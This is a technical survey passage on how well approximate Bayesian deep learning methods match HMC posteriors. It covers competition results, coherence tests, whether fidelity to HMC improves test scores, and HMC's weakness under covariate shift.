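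In the development phase, entrants could compare their predictions with HMC's. They then had to apply their methods to new models and datasets, for which the organisers had replaced the test labels with zeros. For classification, entrants submitted class probabilities. For regression, according to the NeurIPS BDL competition's *Getting Started* guide, they submitted 1,000 samples from the predictive distribution for each test input, which is the form that W₂ needs.

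The contest drew hundreds of submissions. The organisers' report, *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), notes that every winning entry covered several separate regions of the posterior. First place went to Thomas Möllenhoff and four colleagues, who used an ensemble of mean-field variational posteriors. They trained it with an early version of IVON, the variational method that Seligmann and colleagues later tested. The results of the top three entries appear in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024):

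| Place | Method | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 TV | MedMNIST agreement | MedMNIST TV | UCI W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ensemble of IVON posteriors | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| 2 | Ensemble combining SWAG and SGLD | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| 3 | Sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |

On CIFAR-10, agreement and TV rank the second and third entries differently, because the second matched HMC's top class more often but the third had probabilities closer to HMC's. The gap of half a percentage point in agreement could be due to the choice of test images, since two standard errors on either value are about 0.8 points. Still, the reversal is not surprising, because a method can get the classes right and the confidence wrong, as methods C and D above show.

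The ranking also depends on the dataset. The second entry was slightly closer to HMC than the winner on the medical images by both measures, but much further away on the regression problems. A different mix of datasets might have produced a different winner.

These CIFAR-10 distances are about twice those in the 2021 table. The contest used an AlexNet-type network, which is older and simpler than the ResNet-20. Distance from HMC depends partly on how many test images are hard for the network to classify. So the contest winner's TV of 0.198 doesn't show that it was a worse approximation than the mean-field posterior, which had a TV of 0.136 in the 2021 table.

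Seligmann and colleagues also object to comparing methods through contests because entrants tune and modify their algorithms heavily for the specific tasks. The results are therefore less informative about how the underlying methods perform with ordinary settings. In this contest, entrants could even tune their algorithms against HMC predictions during development, which most BNN users can't do.

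### When one local approximation comes closer than an ensemble

Seligmann and colleagues compared their own CIFAR-10 models with the HMC samples from 2021, using the same ResNet-20 design. They concluded that good approximations around a single trained network, such as SWAG and dropout, come closer to HMC than deep ensembles do, whereas the 2021 results seemed to suggest the opposite.

The table gives their results on ordinary test images for a single model and an ensemble of five. It also shows mean confidence, calculated as accuracy minus signed ECE.

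| Method | Agreement, one | Agreement, ensemble | TV, one | TV, ensemble | Mean confidence, one | Mean confidence, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.906 | 0.923 | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.906 | 0.923 | 0.169 | 0.142 | 0.964 | 0.938 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.161 | 0.122 | 0.944 | 0.911 |
| Dropout | 0.920 | 0.930 | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.920 | 0.910 |
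| SWAG | 0.910 | 0.927 | 0.130 | 0.107 | 0.879 | 0.841 |
| iVON | 0.874 | 0.921 | 0.145 | 0.107 | 0.818 | 0.804 |

A single dropout network (0.132) and a single SWAG model (0.130) are closer to HMC by TV than the deep ensemble (0.144). Each took about as long to train as one ordinary network, while the ensemble took five times as long. No single model agrees with HMC more than the deep ensemble does (0.923), though dropout comes close at 0.920, with a margin of error of 0.003.

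Differences in confidence may explain this. HMC's averaged predictions are underconfident on these images, with a mean confidence of only 0.835. Among the ensembles, TV falls or stays level from each row to the next as mean confidence falls from 0.941 to 0.804. SWAG and dropout are less confident than the deep ensemble, which brings their probabilities closer to HMC's. A change in confidence alone doesn't affect agreement, because the top class stays the same. Matching HMC's mean confidence isn't enough for a low TV, though. Among the single models, iVON has the mean confidence closest to HMC's (0.818), but its agreement is the lowest in the table and its TV is no better than the deep ensemble's.

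The conflict with the 2021 results is smaller than it looks. Mean-field variational inference is the only method in the 2021 table that fits a single region of the posterior, and a deep ensemble was closer to HMC than it was. Seligmann and colleagues found the same on both measures for Bayes by Backprop, their standard version of mean-field inference. Their new finding concerns SWAG and dropout, which the 2021 table does not include.

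The two sets of experiments also differ in ways that affect the comparison:

- The deep ensemble had 50 members in 2021 and five in the later study, so the later ensemble probably gives a noisier average. Its TV was 0.144 against 0.115.
- The methods in the later study don't all target the HMC posterior. HMC used a prior variance of 0.2, Bayes by Backprop used 1 and iVON used 0.02. Bayes by Backprop also gave the prior term a weight of 0.2, which makes its posterior colder.
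- iVON's settings included a factor of 10 to account for data augmentation, whereas HMC trained without augmentation.

Each of these could move a method's distance from HMC for reasons that have nothing to do with the shape of its approximation. The later experiment shows which off-the-shelf methods make predictions like those of the 2021 HMC run. (Seligmann and colleagues also acknowledge the doubts about the reference itself.)

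Both studies are consistent with the more limited conclusion that averaging over several separately trained networks helps. For all six methods in the table, the ensemble is closer to HMC than the single model on both measures. SWAG ensembles and iVON ensembles have the lowest TV, 0.107, which is still well above the chain-to-chain value of 0.074. Ensembles of these two types also took the first two places in the competition.

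Balabanov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. Their stochastic ensembles consist of several networks, each trained with dropout or a related method, with random units switched off at prediction time as well. The KL calculation above gives reason to expect an improvement, because random switching adds p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) to the divergence for every unit, where p is the probability of keeping the unit. At p = ½ this lowers the divergence by 0.69 per unit, so a layer of 1,000 units lowers it by 693, compared with 3.9 for ensembling 50 networks. Balabanov and colleagues caution that a lower divergence isn't directly tied to better accuracy or calibration. An approximation that minimises it can also miss important regions of the posterior, because the regions it misses add little to the loss.

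They therefore tested the predictions as well. On the CIFAR datasets, they reproduced the 2021 architecture and compared their ensembles with the published HMC results. Ensembles of dropout networks were closer to HMC on agreement, predictive entropy and other measures than ordinary deep ensembles or ensembles whose members use weights averaged over the end of training. They were also closer than several stochastic-gradient samplers and needed fewer samples at prediction time. The 2021 table doesn't include dropout ensembles.

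A smaller test used two-dimensional points in two classes and a network with two hidden layers of ten units. This was small enough for Balabanov and colleagues to run their own reference, with four NUTS chains of 2,000 samples each. They compared predictions both in the square that contained the training points and in one ten times as wide. The closest method was a new kind of dropout with no dropout rate to tune, in which every unit has two full sets of incoming weights and uses one of them at random. For CIFAR, they instead recommend ordinary dropout ensembles, which did best there.

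More recent work with strict sampling references, such as the 2026 NUTS run by Zhumekenov and colleagues, has used small models too.

### Tests that need no reference

HMC takes too much compute to run on most networks, but one can still check whether a method behaves as exact Bayesian inference would. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested this on artificial regression problems and real image classification. Variational inference, Laplace, SWAG and SGLD all failed. They updated inconsistently, forgot old data when new data arrived in stages, and made predictions that were not coherent with one another.

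Exact inference gives the same answer whether the data arrive together or in batches, because the posterior after the first batch serves as the prior for the second:

p(w | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | w) p(w | D₁)

An approximation replaces p(w | D₁) with something simpler, and whatever it loses at that step is missing from every later one. A linear model shows how this happens. It has two weights with a prior variance of 1 each, the noise variance is 1, and every input is (1, 1), so the data carry information only about the sum of the weights. Two batches of five labels arrive, one averaging 1 and the other 2. The table gives the final prediction at (1, 1):

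| | All ten labels at once | Batch averaging 1 first | Batch averaging 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Mean-field inference | 1.43 | 1.59 | 1.31 |

Mean-field inference gives the exact predictive mean when trained on all ten labels at once. When the labels arrive in two batches, its mean depends on their order and is always too close to the later batch. After the first batch, the mean-field variance of the prediction is 0.33, while the exact variance is 0.18, the same kind of overestimate as in the earlier linear example. Mean-field inference therefore gives the first batch too little weight when the second arrives. Comparing its mean with the exact one after training on all the labels at once would not reveal this error.

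The coherence of predictions is a related property. Let D be the data so far and x′ a new input whose label y′ is still unknown. Exact inference satisfies

p(y | x, D) = Σ_{y′} p(y′ | x′, D) · p(y | x, D, x′, y′)

The current prediction equals the average of the possible updated predictions, weighted by the model's probability for each new label. Suppose a model gives one photograph a probability of 0.65 of showing a cat and another 0.80. If learning that the second photograph shows a cat would raise the first probability to 0.70, then learning that it doesn't must lower it to 0.45, because 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.65. If a method would lower it only to 0.60, the average updated forecast would be 0.68, so the forecast would be expected to rise before any new evidence had come in.

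A faithful approximation must pass these tests, but passing them doesn't show that an approximation is good. A method that ignored all data and always returned the prior's prediction would pass every one, as would exact inference with a poor prior. The size of a failure also can't be converted into a distance from the exact prediction.

SGLD was among the closest methods to HMC in the 2021 table but failed the coherence tests, though on other problems and with other settings. Agreement and TV compare predictions after training on one fixed dataset, while Pituk and colleagues examined what happens as the data change. They advise particular care in using approximate methods for active learning, and for continual and transfer learning, where a model trained on one dataset then learns from another.

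## Do methods closer to HMC score better on test data?

Methods closer to HMC often score better on familiar data, but this isn't guaranteed. A test score depends on how far a method's predictions are from the truth, whereas agreement and total variation (TV) measure how far they are from HMC's predictions. If HMC's predictions are some way from the truth, a method can get closer to the truth while moving further from HMC.

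Suppose that on some group of inputs one of two classes has a true probability of 0.90, and HMC predicts 0.70:

| Prediction | TV from HMC | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (HMC) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.260 | 0.441 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.493 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.398 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.325 |

The predictions 0.65 and 0.75 are equally close to HMC's, but 0.75 scores better than HMC on every metric, while 0.65 scores worse on all of them. The prediction farthest from HMC's has the best scores.

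For the Brier score, the effect splits exactly into two parts. Let t be the true probabilities, p those of HMC and q those of the other method. Then

Brier(q) − Brier(p) = Σ_k (q_k − p_k)² + 2 Σ_k (q_k − p_k)(p_k − t_k).

The sum of squares is the penalty for departing from HMC, and it is never negative. The cross term is negative when the departure is towards the truth. For the prediction 0.75, the two terms are 0.005 and −0.040, a net improvement of 0.035.

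Over a whole test set, the cross terms roughly cancel if a method's departures from HMC are unrelated to HMC's errors, and the method closer to HMC then scores better. They don't cancel if HMC errs consistently in one direction and the approximation departs from HMC in the opposite direction. On CIFAR-10, for example, HMC is underconfident and most of the approximations are more confident than HMC.

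If the labels followed HMC's probabilities, t would equal p, the cross term would vanish, and any departure from HMC would worsen the expected score. Expected NLL would rise by exactly the KL divergence of the method's prediction from HMC's. This holds on average over problems drawn from the model's own prior. Using a test score to measure fidelity to HMC therefore assumes that the prior and likelihood are about right.

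### What a small distance guarantees

If two methods pick the same top class for an image, they are both right or both wrong. Their accuracies can therefore differ by at most one minus their agreement.

The Brier scores of two methods on one image differ by Σ_k (q_k − p_k)(q_k + p_k − 2y_k), where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The second factor lies between −2 and 2, so the difference is at most 2 Σ_k |q_k − p_k|, which is four times the TV. The difference comes close to this limit when both methods are confident in the same wrong class. If HMC gives a wrong class a probability of 1, and another method gives that class 0.99 and the true class 0.01, the Brier score falls from 2 to 1.96 at a TV of 0.01.

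These bounds are too loose to be very informative at the distances from HMC that real methods reach. The deep ensemble in the 2021 CIFAR-10 comparison had an agreement of 91.5% and a TV of 0.115, so its accuracy had to lie within 8.5 percentage points of HMC's and its Brier score within 0.46. The actual gap in accuracy was about one point. The Brier bound is also wide, since a forecaster that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 scores only 0.90.

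NLL has no such bound. Suppose HMC gives the true class a probability of 0.01 on one image in a hundred, another method gives it 10⁻¹⁰ on the same image, and their predictions are otherwise identical. The average TV between them is 0.0001, but the other method's NLL is 0.18 higher.

A small TV between two models does not limit the difference in their ECE either. In an earlier example, a model that always forecast 0.5 had an ECE of 0, although class 1 had a probability of 0.9 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the rest. A model that forecasts 0.501 for the first half and 0.499 for the second differs from it by a TV of only 0.001. But this second model is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.501, so its ECE is 0.399. Signed ECE can change by at most (1 − agreement) + TV, because agreement limits the change in accuracy and TV limits the change in mean confidence.

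### Small problems with a full HMC run

Yao and colleagues compared ten methods with HMC on two regression and two classification problems, all small enough to plot. They ran HMC for 50,000 iterations. They ran each of the other methods with 20 random restarts and kept the run with the best validation log-likelihood.

The table shows seven of the eleven sets of regression results. Band width is the average width of the 95% prediction interval, and a higher log-likelihood is better. Despite its narrow band, probabilistic backpropagation beat HMC on the flat curve, but it failed badly on the winding curve.

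| Method | Flat curve: band width | Flat curve: log-likelihood | Winding curve: band width | Winding curve: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 2.01 | −0.25 | 0.81 | −106.78 |
| SGLD | 2.06 | −0.28 | 1.37 | −3.60 |
| Dropout | 2.12 | −0.33 | 1.64 | −5.99 |
| Ensemble | 2.12 | −0.27 | 1.50 | −6.65 |
| HMC | 3.09 | −0.42 | 1.79 | −1.40 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.24 | −0.45 | 1.67 | −41.12 |
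| SGHMC | 3.71 | −0.53 | 2.62 | −1.27 |

On the flat curve, narrower bands almost always scored better. Across all eleven sets of results, the rank correlation between a narrow band and a high log-likelihood is about 0.94, and HMC came eighth. The noise in the training data alone would give a band 1.96 wide, and the best-scoring method added almost nothing to that for its uncertainty about the curve. Bayes by Backprop, whose band was about as wide as HMC's, had one of the worst scores.

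The test points in this experiment seem to lie exactly on the curve, because probabilistic backpropagation had an average error of 0.12, which would be impossible if they had the noise of the training data (a standard deviation of 0.5). Noise-free test points favour narrow bands, so the gap between the methods is probably somewhat exaggerated, though a rough calculation suggests that HMC and probabilistic backpropagation would rank in the same order with noise.

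On the winding curve, HMC and SGHMC scored best, and methods with too little uncertainty scored much worse. The classification results were similar. In the problem designed to suit the model, the training data left out half of each class's region, so predictions for many test points should have been uncertain. HMC had a log-likelihood of −0.34 and SGHMC −0.33, while the other methods ranged from −0.43 to −2.36. The method with the worst log-likelihood was also the most accurate, at 86% against 83% for HMC.

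Methods closer to HMC therefore tended to score better on test data roughly when HMC's high uncertainty was justified. Yao and colleagues could ensure that it was justified because they generated the data, but they warn that this is hard to check for a large real dataset. They also judged closeness to HMC mostly by comparing plots, so their experiments can't show how strongly it is related to test scores.

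### When the exact posterior is known

In the linear-regression example from the first section, Deshpande and colleagues raised the test log-likelihood by deliberately inflating the variance of an approximation. They also showed that ordinary tuning can have the same effect. They drew 500 points from a curve with a quadratic term, fitted a straight line, and approximated the posterior with SWAG at five learning rates from 0.001 to 10. SWAG overestimated the posterior variance at every learning rate. The largest learning rate gave the best test log-likelihood and the worst approximation. The exact 95% interval for the slope was −1.96 to −1.79, while the best-scoring version of SWAG gave −4.46 to 0.74. Researchers who choose a learning rate by its validation score may therefore unknowingly make the posterior approximation worse.

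This can also happen when the model is correct. In another of their examples, the model was a straight line with the correct noise level, fitted to ten training points. Moderately inflated approximations scored better than the exact posterior, by more than the margin of error, but further inflation made the score worse. With so few points, the exact posterior's prediction was still some distance from the truth.

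The true weights in that example, −2 and −1, were also unlikely under the prior, which favored nearly equal weights. Only about 2.5% of draws from the prior would be as extreme. On average over weights drawn from the prior, no approximation can beat the exact posterior, but a practitioner has one dataset and can't know whether it is typical. Deshpande and colleagues accept that the discrepancy should disappear with enough training data if the model is correct, but add that essentially every real analysis uses a model that is wrong in some respect.

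### Clean and corrupted images

On clean CIFAR-10 images, methods closer to HMC were generally more accurate. Izmailov and colleagues compared seven approximate methods, and ranking them by TV gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy (rank correlation 0.96). On five small regression datasets, HMC itself usually matched or beat the alternatives.

The methods ranked differently on calibration. The deep ensemble and mean-field variational inference had the calibration curves (accuracy plotted against confidence) closest to perfect calibration. SGLD and a version of SGHMC stayed close to HMC's less confident curve. Mean-field inference was farther from HMC than any other method except a single network, so its good calibration came from being more confident than the exact Bayesian prediction would be.

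The CIFAR-10 ensembles that Seligmann and colleagues trained show the same conflict when their distances from HMC stand beside their scores:

| Ensemble of | TV from HMC | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 0.144 | 0.010 | 0.174 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.142 | 0.012 | 0.174 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.122 | 0.018 | 0.228 |
| Dropout | 0.116 | 0.031 | 0.186 |
| SWAG | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.258 |
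| iVON | 0.107 | 0.077 | 0.388 |

The two ensembles closest to HMC have the worst ECE and NLL, and the two farthest from it have the best. This pattern is partly reversed among the single models, where SWAG and dropout are closest to HMC and have the two best NLLs. The cross term explains the difference. An ordinary single network is overconfident, so moving its predictions towards HMC's less confident ones improves its scores. An ensemble is already nearly calibrated, so the same change makes it underconfident.

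HMC was also less accurate than most of these ensembles, having trained on fewer images and without data augmentation. The SWAG ensemble classified about 94% of the test images correctly and HMC about 90%, so by the bound on accuracy, the two must have disagreed on at least about 4% of the images.

The clearest separation between fidelity and test scores comes from CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. Izmailov and colleagues trained every method on clean images and tested it on 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities:

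| | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | TV from HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.133 (between chains) |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.194 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 78.2% | 0.203 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.5% | 73.4% | 0.205 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.245 |
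| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.334 |

HMC lost about 19 points of accuracy under image corruption and ended level with a single network that had been 6 points less accurate on clean images. Its NLL was also poor under most corruptions, while the ECE results were mixed.

The two cyclical samplers are closer to HMC than SGLD is, but 2.4 and 5.4 points less accurate on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues take this as a sign that approximating HMC more closely can reduce robustness. The rest of the table supports this less clearly. Plain SGHMC is also closer to HMC than SGLD is and is almost as accurate as SGLD, and the method farthest from HMC has the lowest accuracy of the seven. Without the single network, the rank correlation between closeness to HMC and accuracy is only 0.09, so distance from HMC barely predicts accuracy on corrupted images.

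### Why HMC does badly on corrupted images

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of the problem to weights about which the training data contain no information. (Covariate shift means that the test inputs come from a different distribution from the training inputs.)

Their simplest example is MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which the pixels near the edge are black (zero) in every image. A weight attached to such a pixel in a fully connected network always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. Its posterior therefore equals its prior, and each HMC sample contains a random value for it. This does no harm while the edge pixels are zero, but if a test image has noise there, the network multiplies the noise by these random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

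The effect can be large. Suppose that 100 of the pixels feeding a hidden unit are always black in training, that each of their weights has a prior variance of 0.2, and that the test noise has a standard deviation of 1. The noise then shifts the unit's input by a random amount with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2), about 4.5.

Averaging over many samples doesn't remove the error, because the units are nonlinear. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. If the input should be 1, but half the samples add 4.5 to it and the other half subtract 4.5, the outputs are 5.5 and 0. Their average is 2.75, while the correct output is 1. In a model that is linear in its weights, the random shifts would cancel in the average prediction.

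Ordinary training avoids this problem. Weight decay pushes a weight towards zero unless a nonzero value fits the data better, so a trained network ignores pixels that never varied in the training data.

Black pixels are a special case. The paper proves that the weights keep their prior distribution along any direction in which the training inputs don't vary. For example, if two pixels have the same value in every training image, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference keeps its prior distribution. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter all over the image, the result holds for the patches that the filter covers.

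The researchers checked this on MNIST by measuring weights along the principal components, the directions in which the images vary most and least. Along the directions with the least variation, HMC's weights almost exactly followed their prior distribution, while the trained network's were near zero. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation hurt both methods about equally, but noise along the 50 directions of least variation hurt only HMC.

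The theory also predicts that random noise should do more damage than shifting, rotating or shearing an image, because noise breaks the regularities of the training images and these geometric changes mostly preserve them. HMC did badly on noise and was most competitive on the geometric changes. In extreme cases, such as MNIST digits with added fog or brightness, a convolutional BNN with a heavy-tailed prior was no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

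These experiments used one HMC chain of 100 iterations per model, which is a weaker reference than the 2021 run. But better sampling would not remove the problem, because the proof concerns the exact posterior. The problem comes from the Gaussian prior, which allows weights on unused pixels to have any plausible size, and HMC correctly reflects this.

The approximate methods avoid this problem because they are inexact. A deep ensemble averages networks trained with weight decay, SWAG collects its weights during the same kind of training, and dropout modifies that training. Mean-field inference can't represent high uncertainty about the difference between two weights together with low uncertainty about their sum. In the earlier linear example, this made its variance far too small for unfamiliar inputs, but here the same error protects the predictions.

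SGLD was the most accurate method on corrupted images. With a small enough step size and a long enough run, it would draw these weights from the prior too, so its robustness may mean that it hadn't converged. In the original HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues suggested that the gains of Bayesian methods on corrupted data may generally be a sign of poor posterior approximation.

### Changing the prior

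Since the prior causes the problem, the remedy in the covariate-shift paper is a better one. The EmpCov prior gives the weights of the first layer a Gaussian distribution with covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, ε is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. Along any principal component, the prior variance is α times the variance of the data plus ε. Weights in directions that never vary are therefore almost fixed at zero, as they are after ordinary training. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

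The EmpCov prior improved HMC's accuracy on most kinds of shift for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and made it competitive with deep ensembles. It helped most with noise and with images from other datasets. It did little alone for a convolutional network on MNIST, and the researchers added a second prior that constrains the sum of each filter's weights. HMC with EmpCov still did worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and the researchers say the two priors don't fully solve the problem.

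Cold posteriors were a less reliable fix. In the original study, lowering the posterior temperature to 0.001 closed the gap to SGD on noisy MNIST digits. Izmailov and colleagues later found that a temperature of 0.01 improved results on some kinds of noise, worsened them on brightness and stripes, and changed them little on average.

### Where fidelity is useful anyway

The discovery about unused pixels is a good argument for accurate inference. Anyone who tested the Gaussian prior with deep ensembles alone would have found it robust, but testing it with HMC revealed a defect and led to a better prior. Similarly, in the flat-curve experiment, only the HMC run showed that the model was more flexible than the data required. Accurate inference is also necessary when the posterior itself is the result, as when a scientist wants to know whether a slope differs from zero.

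Exact inference may also be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, even when it classifies them badly. Izmailov and colleagues used model confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from images in other datasets. HMC had an AUROC of 0.857 on CIFAR-100 and 0.881 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, while a deep ensemble had 0.853 on both. A method designed for this task reached 0.991 on SVHN.

Test scores on fixed data also can't detect inconsistent updates in models that keep learning. Pituk and colleagues showed that common approximations update inconsistently, and *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) worked out when this affects decisions. The paper's incoherence ratio needs neither HMC nor test data. It is computed by simulating future labels from the model's own predictions, updating the model on them, and checking whether the updated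 predictions shift in a systematic direction. The ratio is the squared size of that shift divided by the spread of the updated predictions around their average. It is zero for exact inference, which produces no systematic shift.

They also measure inconsistency as a betting loss. If a model's current prediction and its average updated prediction differ by a TV distance of D, someone who knows how the model updates could offer it bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss of up to D/(1 + D) of its money. In the earlier example, where the forecast was 0.65 and its updated versions averaged 0.68, the guaranteed loss could reach 2.9%.

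The practical consequences appear in active learning, where a standard rule picks the input whose label should most reduce the uncertainty of later predictions. One formula compares the expected uncertainty after updating on the label with the uncertainty of the current prediction, and another compares it with the uncertainty of the average updated prediction. The two formulas are identical for exact inference, so researchers use them interchangeably.

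Reason and colleagues tried both formulas with mean-field inference in a Bayesian linear regression that started with 25 points and acquired 100 more. With the formula based on the current prediction, the model chose worse data than random selection would have. With the other formula, the same model came within 0.008 of exact inference's NLL. The approximation was no closer to the exact posterior in the second case, so most of the harm came from the first formula, which assumes exact updating.

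They then tested eight approximate methods on classification problems generated by random networks. For every method, the two formulas chose different data in 26% to 80% of decisions, and the formula based on the current prediction did worse on average. The incoherence ratio was a good guide to how much a method's inconsistency distorted the formula, but it didn't predict how much a changed choice would worsen the results, which depended on the model's accuracy.

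Bayes by Backprop and a transformer trained to make predictions directly from a dataset had about the same incoherence ratio. The formulas disagreed on 80% of decisions for Bayes by Backprop and 26% for the transformer, and a disagreement increased NLL by 0.030 and 0.0035, respectively. Consistency is a separate property from closeness to HMC, so these results support only the part of the argument for fidelity that concerns updating.

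Supporters of sampling methods add that better inference has recently improved both calibration and NLL. Sommer and Rügamer cite a network with 73 million weights, on which the sampler SMS-UBU had an NLL of 0.31 and an adaptive calibration error of 0.005. Stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights reached during training into one network, had an NLL of 0.56 and an adaptive calibration error of 0.014. Paulin and colleagues report that SMS-UBU was significantly better calibrated than ordinary training on three image datasets.

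These are large improvements, but they are measured against a single network. Averaging many networks usually improves on one overconfident network, whether or not the averaged networks are faithful posterior samples. SMS-UBU also samples only the area around each trained network, which may protect it from the random weights that hurt HMC. The gains don't extend to every score. In another result that Sommer and Rügamer collect, SGHMC sampled 218 million of the weights of a Llama 3 language model. Compared with SGD, it raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, but its loss on English text was worse, at 4.40 against 4.20.
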